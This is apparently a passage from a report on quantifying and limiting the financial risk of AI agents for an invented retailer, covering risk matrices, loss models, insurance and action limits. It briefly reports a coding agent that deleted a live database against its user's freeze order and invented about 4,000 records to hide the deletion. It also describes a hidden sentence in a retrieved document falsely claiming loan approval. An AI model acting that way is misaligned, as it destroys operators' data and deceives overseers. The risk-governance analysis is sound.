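Scores like these closely resemble the risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood and severity ratings. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

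*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, and the ten-pound leak would get the higher rating because each spill is worse. But the small leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week. The retailer's refund agents could similarly cause small, frequent losses that add up to a large one.

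The underlying problem is that these ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they show order but not distance. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Suppose one agent has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5, for a product of 10, and another has an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 3, for a product of 9. If the company relabels impact levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 4, their order stays the same, but the second agent now scores 12 and ranks above the first.

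Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) quotes Cox as saying that matrices separate serious risks from trivial ones, as their defenders claim, when the likelier risks are also the more severe. But Cox says a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks are small and rare ones are large. The retailer probably faces the second situation, with many small refund errors and a few large payment frauds.

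Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infection risks from blood transfusions in Canada. The rarer infections were generally more severe, which is the condition under which Cox's warning applies. Even so, every infection the matrix rated medium was a greater risk than every infection it rated low, although the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Wrong rankings appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections that fitted the trend in the data. They concluded that organizations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. The test was mild because none of the real infections rated higher than medium.

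Talbot also defends matrices as an inexpensive way to set priorities and start a discussion, but he agrees that multiplying likelihood by consequence "sets them up to fail". If a company does show its board a matrix, the labels matter. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, who compared risks better when the labels rose in proportion to the real quantities, such as 1, 5, 25 and 125 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

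### What a score can feed into

An organization can reasonably use a score to decide which agents the risk team examines first, how much testing each needs before release and how senior a manager must approve it. Mistakes at this stage are easy to correct if reviewers can move an agent up the ranking. The retailer should move its refund agents up because of their exposure.

The retailer cannot use a score in the risk appetite itself, because the appetite is a total and scores cannot be added together. Vatanpour and colleagues cite the international standard, under which no number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A score of 22.8 out of 38 also does not correspond to any probability or sum of money that the retailer could compare with a tolerance.

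A score is also poor evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose the retailer gives its clerk an hour to object before each payment goes out. The payment agent's autonomy rating falls from 4 to 2 and its score from 22.8 to 13.2, which moves it to the bottom tier as soon as the rule takes effect. If the clerk never spots a forged invoice, the retailer will lose as much to the criminal as before. The clerk's check is the step in the misuse chain that has to work, so the retailer needs to run a seeded test on it.

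## Stating the appetite as probabilities and losses

A board can compare an agent's risk with the losses the organization can afford only if both are in the same units. For most harms, this means stating an amount of money and the probability of losing it.

### From capacity to a statement

Suppose the invented retailer makes $20 million a year in profit and could lose $60 million in one year before breaking the terms of its bank loans. That $60 million is its risk capacity. It also has to cover losses from a recession, a warehouse fire or the failure of a big supplier, so the retailer can allot only part of it to losses caused by the agents.

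The directors can start from losses they can picture. If the agents cost the retailer $5 million in a year, it would have to postpone opening new shops. A loss of $20 million would wipe out the year's profit. The directors can also compare the agents' routine losses with the $4 million a year that the agents save. They approve this statement:

> The company accepts an expected loss from AI agents of up to $1 million a year. The chance that agents cost it more than $5 million in a year must not exceed 5 percent, and the chance that they cost it more than $20 million must not exceed 0.5 percent.

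No formula derives these figures from the capacity, and another board with the same accounts might accept half as much risk. But the directors should choose their limits before they see the analysts' estimate. Otherwise they may choose limits that the estimate happens to meet.

The Financial Stability Board wants a risk appetite statement to include the assumptions behind the business plan and to use measures of loss that a firm can add up and divide. A firm can easily add up expected losses, but not the chances of exceeding a given loss. If the payment agent and the coding agents each have a 2 percent chance of losing over $5 million, the chance that all the agents together lose over $5 million could be 2 percent if one fault causes both losses, or more than 4 percent if smaller losses also accumulate. The retailer therefore has to model its agents together.

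### What each kind of tolerance controls

An expected loss is the average annual loss over many imagined years. It suits frequent, small losses, because the finance department can budget for them. But losing $1 million every year and having a 1 percent chance each year of losing $100 million both give an expected loss of $1 million a year, and the retailer would survive only the first.

A limit on the chance of exceeding a given loss deals with this directly. Norway's sovereign wealth fund sets its tolerance for operational risk this way, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) prefers the same approach for AI developers. But such a limit doesn't restrict how large losses beyond the threshold can be. The retailer could meet its 5 percent limit whether its bad years cost $6 million or $600 million, so the board added a second limit at $20 million.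 The board could also have limited the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

For harms that are hard to express in money, Campos and colleagues suggest describing an event and limiting its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The description has to be precise enough for two people to agree on whether the event happened, such as "an agent publishes the home addresses of more than 10,000 customers" rather than "serious damage to customers' trust."

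An agent that pays invoices always has some chance of paying a forged one. Boards are often tempted to declare "zero tolerance" for fraud or data leaks, but the retailer could meet that standard for invoice fraud only by taking away the agent's authority to pay. If the board wants that, it should write a ban, which anyone can check against the agent's permissions. If it doesn't, declaring zero tolerance gives managers no guidance and may discourage staff from reporting frauds. Zero tolerance does make sense for a deliberate act by an employee, such as hiding a breach from the board, because the employee can always choose not to do it.

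### Modelling how often and how much

To find out whether it is within its appetite, the retailer has to estimate how often each harmful event happens and how much it costs. The usual business method for estimating both is FAIR, or Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which Wang, Neil and Fenton describe as one of the most popular quantitative models in cybersecurity. The Open Group, an industry consortium, publishes it as a standard.

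The analyst first defines a countable loss event, such as "the payment agent pays a forged invoice" rather than "AI risk". The analyst then estimates ranges for the event's frequency and cost, and combines them by simulation. The telecoms company Swisscom adopted the method after its security team found that nobody could say exactly what "red" or "high" meant on its risk charts, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*.

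The retailer models three events:

| Event | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent pays a refund that is not due | 10,000 (0.5% of 2,000,000 decisions) | $40 | $400,000 |
| Payment agent pays a forged invoice | 2 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Coding agent makes a destructive change to live systems | 0.1 | Median $2 million, mean $4.1 million | $411,000 |
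| Total | | | $911,000 |

The third event is realistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes. The agent also made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion.

The cost of a destructive change could vary enormously, so the retailer uses a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Half of the losses are below the median of $2 million. The spread, called sigma, is 1.2, so about two thirds of losses fall between $0.6 million and $6.6 million. A few much larger losses raise the mean to 2 × *e*^(1.2²/2), or $4.1 million.

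The computer now simulates a year. It draws the number of destructive changes, which is zero in about nine years out of ten, and draws a cost for each one. It adds $500,000 for the wrong refunds and forged invoices, which vary little by comparison. After 100,000 simulated years, it counts how many ended above each amount. The result is a *loss exceedance curve*:

| Loss in a year of more than | Chance |
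|---|---|
| $1 million | 8.4% |
| $2 million | 5.8% |
| $5 million | 2.5% |
| $10 million | 1.0% |
| $20 million | 0.3% |
| $50 million | 0.04% |

A director can check the main figures with a calculator. With $500,000 of routine losses, a year's losses exceed $5 million if a destructive change costs more than $4.5 million. On the logarithmic scale, that cost is ln(4.5/2)/1.2, or 0.68 standard deviations above the median, and 25 percent of destructive changes cost more. Multiplying that share by the 0.1 destructive changes expected each year gives a 2.5 percent annual chance of losing more than $5 million. For $20 million, the same calculation gives a cost 1.90 standard deviations above the median, which 2.9 percent of destructive changes exceed, and an annual chance of 0.3 percent.

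The retailer is within all three limits. The curve also shows why the average alone would mislead the board. The agents cost about $500,000 in most years, but an average of nearly $8 million in the worst 5 percent of years.

The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lets analysts present either the whole distribution or a single figure, such as the average or the most likely value. The most likely value would be the worst choice for a risk like this one, because it is about $500,000, roughly what the retailer would lose if destructive changes were impossible.

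### How much depends on the guesses

The retailer can estimate how often refunds are wrong by checking a sample, but it has never had a destructive change, so the frequency of 0.1 a year is a guess. In the next table, we change one assumption at a time.

| | Expected loss | Over $5 million | Over $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's limit | $1 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| Model as it stands | $0.91 million | 2.5% | 0.3% |
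| Destructive changes half as frequent (0.05 a year) | $0.71 million | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Destructive changes twice as frequent (0.2 a year) | $1.3 million | 5% | 0.6% |
| Costs more spread out (sigma 1.6) | $1.2 million | 3% | 0.8% |
| Three times as many agents, equally reliable | $2.7 million | 9% | 1% |

A frequency of 0.125, or one destructive change every eight years instead of every ten, would already breach the limit on expected loss. No realistic amount of testing would reveal that difference. The Open Group calls an estimate usefully precise when more precision would not change the decision. A frequency "between 0.05 and 0.2" is not precise enough for the retailer by that standard, because its agents are within the appetite at one end of the range and outside it at the other. The board can ask for better evidence or stronger safeguards, or accept that it may be over its limit.

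Tripling the fleet breaches all three limits even though no agent has become worse, because the retailer now has three times as many refund decisions, forgeries and released changes. The chance of losing over $5 million is 9 percent by the hand calculation and nearly 10 percent in a simulation that also counts years with two moderate losses. A report to the board that gave only the error rate would not show this increase in risk.

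The model also leaves out the courier failure, because it treats wrong refunds as independent mistakes. In that failure, the agents misread a new tracking code for a month and lose up to $6.7 million. If this had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, it would add about $134,000 to the expected loss, bringing the total to $1.04 million, which is over the limit. The chance of losing over $5 million would rise to about 4.5 percent. If the warehouse compared refunds with returned stock daily instead of monthly, the same failure would cost at most about $220,000.

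Analysts also make arithmetic mistakes. FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* considers an agent that checks 500 suppliers a day and writes to them about security problems. If 0.5 percent of the checks go wrong, the agent would send 2.5 bad messages a day, or about 900 a year, but the article counts 2.5 a week. At a cost of at least $50,000 per incident, the article's figure, the yearly loss would be over $45 million, not the $6 million to $12 million the article gives.

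The corrected figure is not believable either, because most badly worded emails cost nothing. FAIR distinguishes how often something goes wrong from how often it causes a loss, but the example does not. The article still uses its $12 million figure to promise the board a return of nearly 150 times the cost of the safeguards.

### Estimates from experts

When no data are available, analysts ask experts for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends using a formal procedure, choosing experts with different backgrounds, and training them so that events they call 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time. In the Delphi method, a common procedure, the experts make separate estimates, see a summary of one another's answers, and then revise their own.

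The way the retailer combines the engineers' estimates can determine whether it is within its appetite. Suppose five engineers put the frequency of destructive changes at 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 a year. The median is 0.1, the figure in the model. The average is 0.154, which gives an expected loss of $1.13 million. Because expected loss rises in proportion to frequency, a board that trusts the five engineers equally should use the average for that limit. At a minimum, the analysts should tell the directors that using the average puts the retailer over a limit it meets with the median.

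Researchers have begun to build models like these for the harm AI could do to society. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that starts from the risk with little or no AI. Experts estimate how much a model with given test results would add to that risk, and a simulation turns their uncertainty into a range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to hacking, and estimates the risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm per successful attack.

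The retailer could break down its forged invoices the same way. Ten criminals who each send four forgeries a year, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would account for the two that the agent pays. If cheap AI tools let each criminal send forty, the agent would pay twenty, and the retailer would lose $1 million a year to forgeries alone, even though its agent had not changed.

These models are accurate only if their estimates are. The hacking study used estimates from nine cybersecurity experts and from language models. One expert checked the language models' estimates for implausible values, but this would not catch a wrong estimate that looked plausible. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), some participants doubted that expert estimation would work for such a new and technical subject, partly because few people understand both AI development and the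 field at risk. Participants also wanted to know whether language models, which are cheaper and easier to find, could replace the experts, but there is still little evidence that their estimates are reliable.

The problem is milder for a retailer, because its engineers know their own systems and its board only needs to know whether the company is within a limit. Still, a simulation cannot add information that the engineers lacked, so simulating a hundred thousand years from one guess does not make the guess more accurate.

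### Harm to people outside the company

The main objection to setting an appetite this way is that a company's capacity covers only its own losses and leaves out harm to others. If an agent exposes the records of 500,000 customers and each loses $200, the total harm is $100 million, but the retailer can pay only $60 million before it breaks its loan terms. A board that thinks only about the company's survival has little reason to distinguish a loss of $100 million from one of $1 billion, because the company fails in both cases.

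The objection applies to small harms too. The model includes the $40 a retailer loses when its refund agent wrongly pays a claim, but not the $40 a customer loses when the agent wrongly refuses one. Ten thousand such refusals a year would cost customers $400,000. The retailer could reduce its measured risk by making the agent refuse more often.

Legal liability can bring other people's losses into the model by making the company pay for the harm it causes. Trout and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which had to honor a refund policy its chatbot invented. But the company pays only if customers notice the harm, trace it to the agent and think it worth a claim, which few will do over $40. A company also cannot pay more than it has. It cannot easily recover the money from its model supplier either, because suppliers often disclaim responsibility for such losses, according to *When Agent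 Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims more than the company could afford, and an insurer has a reason to look for risks that the company has ignored. But insurers have little claims data on agents, so they need another way to set a price.

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

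The product of the first three terms is the expected loss. For the refund agents, it would be $40 × 0.5% × 2,000,000, or $400,000. The next two terms adjust for the agent's design and safeguards and for the industry. The accumulation term covers the risk that one cause will produce claims from many customers at once. The insurer uses tests in place of claims data. It runs simulated attacks to estimate how bad a failure could be, and trials under normal conditions to estimate how often the agent fails.

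The report's lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the idea. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to combine a standard, audits that try to make an agent fail, and insurance priced based on how safe the agent appears. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, says its certification under that standard makes it possible to insure against an agent giving a customer wrong information. AIUC therefore helps define safety, measure it and sell insurance based on the measurement. Unlike most auditors, though, whoever pays the claims loses money if the tests are too easy.

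The retailer gains little by insuring its wrong refunds. If the insurer's profit margin is 20 percent and there are no other adjustments, the retailer would pay $500,000 a year to recover $400,000. It has more reason to insure rare, large losses. In the retailer's model, a policy for losses between $5 million and $20 million would pay out about $130,000 a year on average and reduce the chance that the retailer bears more than $5 million from 2.5 to 0.3 percent.

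The policy would cost well over $130,000. Xu and colleagues add two charges to the price, one a percentage of the expected loss and the other a percentage of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. If the insurer sets the first at 20 percent and the second at 10 percent, the policy costs about $400,000 a year. The second charge is larger because the insurer must keep money available for years when it pays $15 million.

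Xu and colleagues also show mathematically why insurers worry about a faulty model update. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a failure would raise each customer's expected loss by $1 million. The standard deviation of the insurer's average loss per customer then never falls below about $99,500, however many customers it signs up.

They propose pricing each monitored task, because a model that is harmless in a test system can be ruinous in a payment system. Among simulated customers, pricing by task cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. That result is weak evidence about real losses, since the researchers' own rules generated the losses that the method predicted. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, their risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

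Another 1,000 real runs gave a result more useful to the retailer. The researchers stepped in when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review, which cut the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent, though those losses were also modelled. Unlike insurance, which only changes who pays for a deleted database, a safeguard can stop the agent from deleting it.

### What insurers exclude

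Until recently, many business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the organization that drafts standard US policy wording introduced optional exclusions for general liability insurance. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that one of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any model that produces text or code. To illustrate the insurers' concern, Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI camera on a production line, which could lead to thousands of identical claims rather than one bad unit.

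*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers have since asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Trout and colleagues write that US regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' AI exclusion forms. These exclusions are directly relevant to the objection about outsiders, because general liability insurance pays people whom a business has injured.

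Insurers that cover cyber risk have been less strict. Most are clarifying how their existing terms apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The difficult claims are those with no attacker, where an agent causes a loss through access that the company deliberately gave it, as with the retailer's destructive change. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for failures that hit many companies at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed.

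Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports a gloomier view from Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells underwriters the evidence they need to price AI, so she benefits if companies worry about losing cover. The retailer can find out where it stands by asking its insurer in writing whether its policy covers each event in its model.

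Separate policies for AI are becoming available. Armilla AI (2026) offers cover of up to $25 million per organization, including for agents, and Trout and colleagues found limits of up to $50 million. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched a policy covering small firms' liability for their agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The $25 million and $50 million limits would be enough for the retailer's policy, which covers losses between $5 million and $20 million, but not for the $100 million data leak.

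A policy may also exclude the failure that the retailer most needs to insure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because three suppliers account for over 80 percent of the market. They admit that without detailed logs nobody could distinguish such a fault from a mistake by the company that deployed the agent. The retailer should therefore calculate its position against the limits with and without insurance.

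Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to cover most of anything much larger. They also expect insurers to struggle with criminal misuse, because insurance can encourage criminals by making victims more likely to pay.

### Tolerances set by regulators

When neither the company nor its insurer can pay for the harm, someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues argue that a regulator should decide through a democratic process, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The researchers convert this to one in 114,155 years of flying, which assumes the aircraft flies continuously. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours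 a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours.

A large reserve or good insurance does not allow an aircraft manufacturer to relax this limit, which is the main advantage of a tolerance set from outside. But a limit per hour does not cap the total harm. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years and still meet the standard, and a fleet three times as large could have three in the same period. The retailer's limits instead cap the loss per year, so if the retailer triples its fleet, each agent has to become safer.

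Regulators would find it hard to copy the aviation standard for agents in general. An hour of flight carries broadly similar dangers on different aircraft, while one action by an agent might refund $40 or delete a database. A standard would need a separate unit for each kind of work. For example, the retailer assumes in its model that one in every 500,000 changes its coding agents release is destructive, and that figure doesn't measure how safely another company's agent pays invoices.

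Until regulators set such limits, Campos and colleagues want AI developers to state their own tolerances openly, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Companies that deploy agents could do something similar on a smaller scale. The retailer's board could cap wrongful refusals at 0.5 percent of decisions, the same rate it assumes for wrong refunds. It could also require a less than 1 percent chance each year that an agent publishes the home addresses of more than 10,000 customers, however little the leak would cost the retailer.

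## Turning the appetite into limits on what agents may do

The retailer's board has accepted a 5 percent chance that its agents will cost the company more than $5 million in a year. Payment software cannot enforce that limit, because when an agent asks to pay an invoice, the software can check the amount, the payee and the number of payments already sent that hour, but not how one more payment changes the odds of exceeding $5 million that year. Somebody has to translate the board's figures into conditions that a program can test before each action.

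### Pairing a risk with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues link the tolerance to a risk indicator and a control indicator. For a given tolerance, each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator. Fixing any two of the three values determines the third.

Suppose the retailer allots $100,000 a year to forged invoices, the amount its loss model already expects. Its risk indicator is the number of forgeries that arrive in a year. Its control indicator is the share that its safeguards stop before the agent pays. If each forgery that gets through costs $50,000, the expected loss is

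forgeries × (1 − share stopped) × $50,000

and the tolerance of $100,000 requires the following:

| Forgeries a year | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 40 | 95% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 400 | 99.5% |

In the last row, cheap AI tools multiply the number of forgeries by ten. If the safeguards still stopped only 95 percent of them, forgeries alone would use up the $1 million the board allows for all agents combined.

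Campos and colleagues observe that AI developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so the main thing a developer can vary is how capable its model becomes. A retailer, by contrast, can decide which invoices its agent may pay, even though it can't control how many forged ones arrive and may not be able to stop 99.5 percent of them.

The method's weak point is the risk model that links the indicators to the tolerance. The formula assumes that the forgeries the safeguards miss cost as much as the ones they stop. Suppose that 36 of the 40 forgeries are crude demands for $20,000 and four are well-researched demands for $320,000, so the average is still $50,000. If the safeguards stop 38, exactly 95 percent, but miss two of the large ones, the retailer loses $640,000 even though both indicators are at their required levels.

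In an example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must reach a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent a year. They call the example fictional and concede that such links between test scores, security and risk are hard to establish with current methods.

A cap on each payment makes the retailer less dependent on its risk model. If the agent cannot pay more than $50,000 without a person's approval, two missed forgeries cost at most $100,000.

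### Kinds of limit

Most limits on an agent restrict the size of an action, the number of actions, the things the agent can reach or the time it can go on. The payment agent could have all of these:

| Limit | Example for the payment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per action | $50,000 per payment | The agent splits a $200,000 invoice into four |
| Total per day | $1 million | A cap that resets at midnight allows $2 million in the hours around it |
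| Actions per hour | 20 payments | A thief needs only one |
| Read or write access | The agent reads suppliers' bank details but cannot change them | The agent leaks what it reads |
| Reversibility | Payments to a new account wait 24 hours | Nobody looks during the wait |
| Approval threshold | A clerk approves any payment to an account that changed in the past month | The clerk approves without checking |
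| Time to stop | Staff can cut off the agent's access within an hour | Nobody notices that there is anything to stop |

A limit has to leave room for ordinary work. The agent makes 20,000 payments a year, or about 80 each working day and ten an hour, so a limit of 20 an hour allows for a busy morning. The $1 million daily cap works only if those 80 payments average less than $12,500. If the cap stops legitimate payments every week, staff will get used to overriding it.

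The company also has to decide what each limit attaches to. If each copy of an agent may make 20 payments an hour, an engineer who starts two more copies to clear a backlog raises the total limit from 20 to 60. Attaching the limit to the bank account instead of to each copy avoids this.

### A bound on the loss

Three of these limits together put a ceiling on what a runaway agent can pay out. If the agent can take at most *r* actions an hour and runs for *t* hours before somebody stops it, it takes at most *r* × *t* actions. If none of them can move more than *a* dollars, then

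loss ≤ *a* × *r* × *t*

The payment agent's maximum is $3 million ($50,000 × 20 × 3 hours). Stopping the agent within one hour or capping it at $1 million in any 24 hours would reduce that maximum to $1 million.

The bound does not depend on how likely the agent is to fail, which is the figure the retailer knows least about. Even if every payment for three hours went to a thief, the agents' losses for the year would be below the board's $5 million threshold, at about $3.5 million including the usual $500,000 of wrong refunds and forged invoices.

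The time to stop is the easiest of the three terms to underestimate, because it is measured from the first wrong payment, not from when somebody notices. If the agent starts making wrong payments at 9 p.m. on Friday and the finance department finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday, *t* is 60 hours and the bound is $60 million, the retailer's entire risk capacity. The account would probably run out of money before then. With a cap of $1 million in any 24 hours, the retailer would lose at most $3 million over the same weekend, so the daily cap is the better protection when nobody is at work.

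These limits do little against theft spread over many payments. An employee who has the agent pay a shell company $49,000 once a week stays just under the cap on each payment and takes $2.5 million in a year. The formula still holds, but *t* is now a year, and only detecting the theft can shorten it.

### What the bound leaves out

The formula covers money that the agent sends. A data leak may involve no payment, so the retailer needs a similar limit on the number of customer records exposed. Its refund agents make about 228 decisions an hour. If the software lets them open one customer's file per decision, a three-hour leak would expose about 700 customers, and exposing 500,000 would take three months. If they can query the whole customer database, a single query could expose that many.

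For the coding agents, nobody can say what *a* is, because a single change to a live system might cost nothing or $20 million. The company has to rely on restricting the agents' access and keeping their changes reversible, for example with backups that the agents cannot delete, or a rule that every change runs in one shop for a day before it reaches the others.

The bound also covers only one kind of agent at a time, and a common-cause failure would hit all three. Suppose the supplier of the shared model releases a faulty update. The payment agent reaches its $1 million cap. The refund agents approve every claim for a day, which costs $220,000, assuming the warehouse now compares refunds with returned stock daily. A coding agent makes one destructive change, which costs $4.1 million on average. The total is about $5.3 million.

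If the retailer puts the chance of such an update at 2 percent a year, the expected loss rises by about $106,000. The agents' separate failures already account for $911,000 of the $1 million the board allows, which leaves $89,000. The retailer could cut the rate of wrong refunds from 0.5 to 0.47 percent, which lowers the expected loss by $24,000, and set the $106,000 aside as a reserve that no department may use. The chance of losing more than $5 million would rise from 2.5 to about 3.2 percent, still within the board's limit of 5 percent.

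Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a budget that a company divides among the things it wants its models to do. Unless the company reserves part of the budget for shared failures, the departments will divide all of it among themselves, because no department is responsible for those failures. The 2 percent reserve is a guess, but a company that leaves it out is in effect assuming that the risk of shared failures is zero.

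### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Since 2011, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) has required US brokers that trade directly on an exchange to enforce limits like these on their trading systems. The systems must reject any order that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must keep the financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot switch them off to trade faster. The chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply.

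On 1 August 2012 one of those brokers, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute malfunction. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to the market, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The update reused an old switch, which turned the function back on. While handling 212 customer orders, the server kept buying and selling after the orders were filled, and made 4 million trades.

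Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block could have acted within seconds.

Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies.

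When it announced the $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) also criticized how Knight had reviewed its safeguards. Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, when it should have considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. The retailer could make the same mistake. If its $1 million daily cap is only a written policy, which the finance department checks against the bank statement each morning, the cap may pass every review and still not stop a payment.

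An automatic limit can also be too high to matter. For example, a cap of $20 million a day on the payment agent would pass a review that checked only whether a cap existed. Examiners at FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still find firms with unreasonable capital thresholds and firms that exempt some types of order from their checks, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. They have also found firms without adequate procedures to make sure that temporary limit increases end.

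### Error budgets

Companies that run large websites limit accumulated failure as well as single actions. An *error budget* is the amount of failure a service may have in a period. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* defines it as 1 minus the service's target. A service that aims for 99.99 percent availability has a budget of 0.01 percent, or about four minutes in a 30-day month. Developers may release new features until the budget runs out, and then only urgent fixes until the service has regained some of its budget or the month ends.

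This approach is attractive because the developers and the people responsible for reliability agree on the number beforehand. When the budget is spent, nobody has to argue about whether things are bad enough to slow down. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* describes the halt as permission for a team to work only on reliability, not as a punishment.

The retailer could give its refund agents an error budget of 0.5 percent of decisions, or about 770 wrong refunds in four weeks. If the agents exceeded it, the engineers would stop giving them new tools and higher limits until the error rate came down.

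Halting releases would not be enough on its own. It works for a website because the company's own changes cause many of the failures. But an agent can get worse because the model supplier changed something or fraudsters found a new trick, and it will keep making wrong refunds while releases are halted. So when the budget is spent, the company should also reduce what the agents may do, for example by sending every refund over $20 to a person.

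Halts can also cause failures. When developers keep writing code during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) expects an unusual number of failures in the week after the freeze ends. It also recommends counting errors over a rolling period, so that the response to a failure depends less on its date. If the budget instead resets each month, a failure on the 30th no longer counts on the 1st.

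An error budget suits failures that are frequent and easy to count. It doesn't suit forged invoices, because the retailer expects to pay two a year and may not learn of them for weeks. The budget also depends on honest counting, and customer service has a reason to find fewer wrong refunds if it loses authority whenever it reports too many. Someone outside the department should therefore check the sample.

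### A catalogue of capabilities

A bank with hundreds of agents would struggle to design limits for each one from scratch. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting limits for capabilities instead. A capability is a bounded set of actions, such as retrieving documents or calculating ratios, together with the tools it may use, the constraints on it and the evidence that it works. The bank would test each capability once and list it in a catalogue. A new agent built from listed capabilities would inherit their tests and limits. The bank would reassess only where the new use brings more autonomy, stronger permissions, worse consequences or more exposure, or makes failures harder to undo.

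An organization can also limit an agent by fixing the order of its steps. In one paper's main example, an agent drafts a memo on a company that wants a loan. It retrieves the accounts, calculates ratios, writes the memo and releases it. The software blocks the release until a person has logged an approval. If a retrieved document contains a hidden sentence saying that the credit committee has already approved the loan, an agent that was only instructed to wait for approval might believe it. The software would still block the release, because it checks for the logged approval.

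Another check recalculates the figures with an ordinary calculator. In the example, the agent counts the company's earnings twice and reports that they cover its debts 2.82 times instead of 1.82. Recalculating the ratio would reveal the error, which a language model reviewing the memo might miss because 2.82 is a plausible figure.

Szpruch and colleagues sort uses of AI into four tiers, and the controls get stricter as authority and consequences increase:

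| Tier | What the system does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts and recommends | Read-only access; a person takes any important step |
| Bounded workflow | Carries out several steps, mostly reversible | A list of approved tools; approval before it writes or sends anything |
| High-impact | Influences or takes actions with serious consequences | Software checks permission at every step |
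| Critical autonomous | Commits to significant, possibly irreversible actions alone | Everything forbidden unless expressly allowed; any violation stops the run |

They give autonomous transactions as a typical use in the critical tier, so the retailer's payment agent probably belongs there. The scoring formula of Narayanan and Nagaraj put the same agent in the middle of three tiers. The choice of method would therefore decide whether a person has to approve the agent's largest payments, and the board may never hear about that choice.

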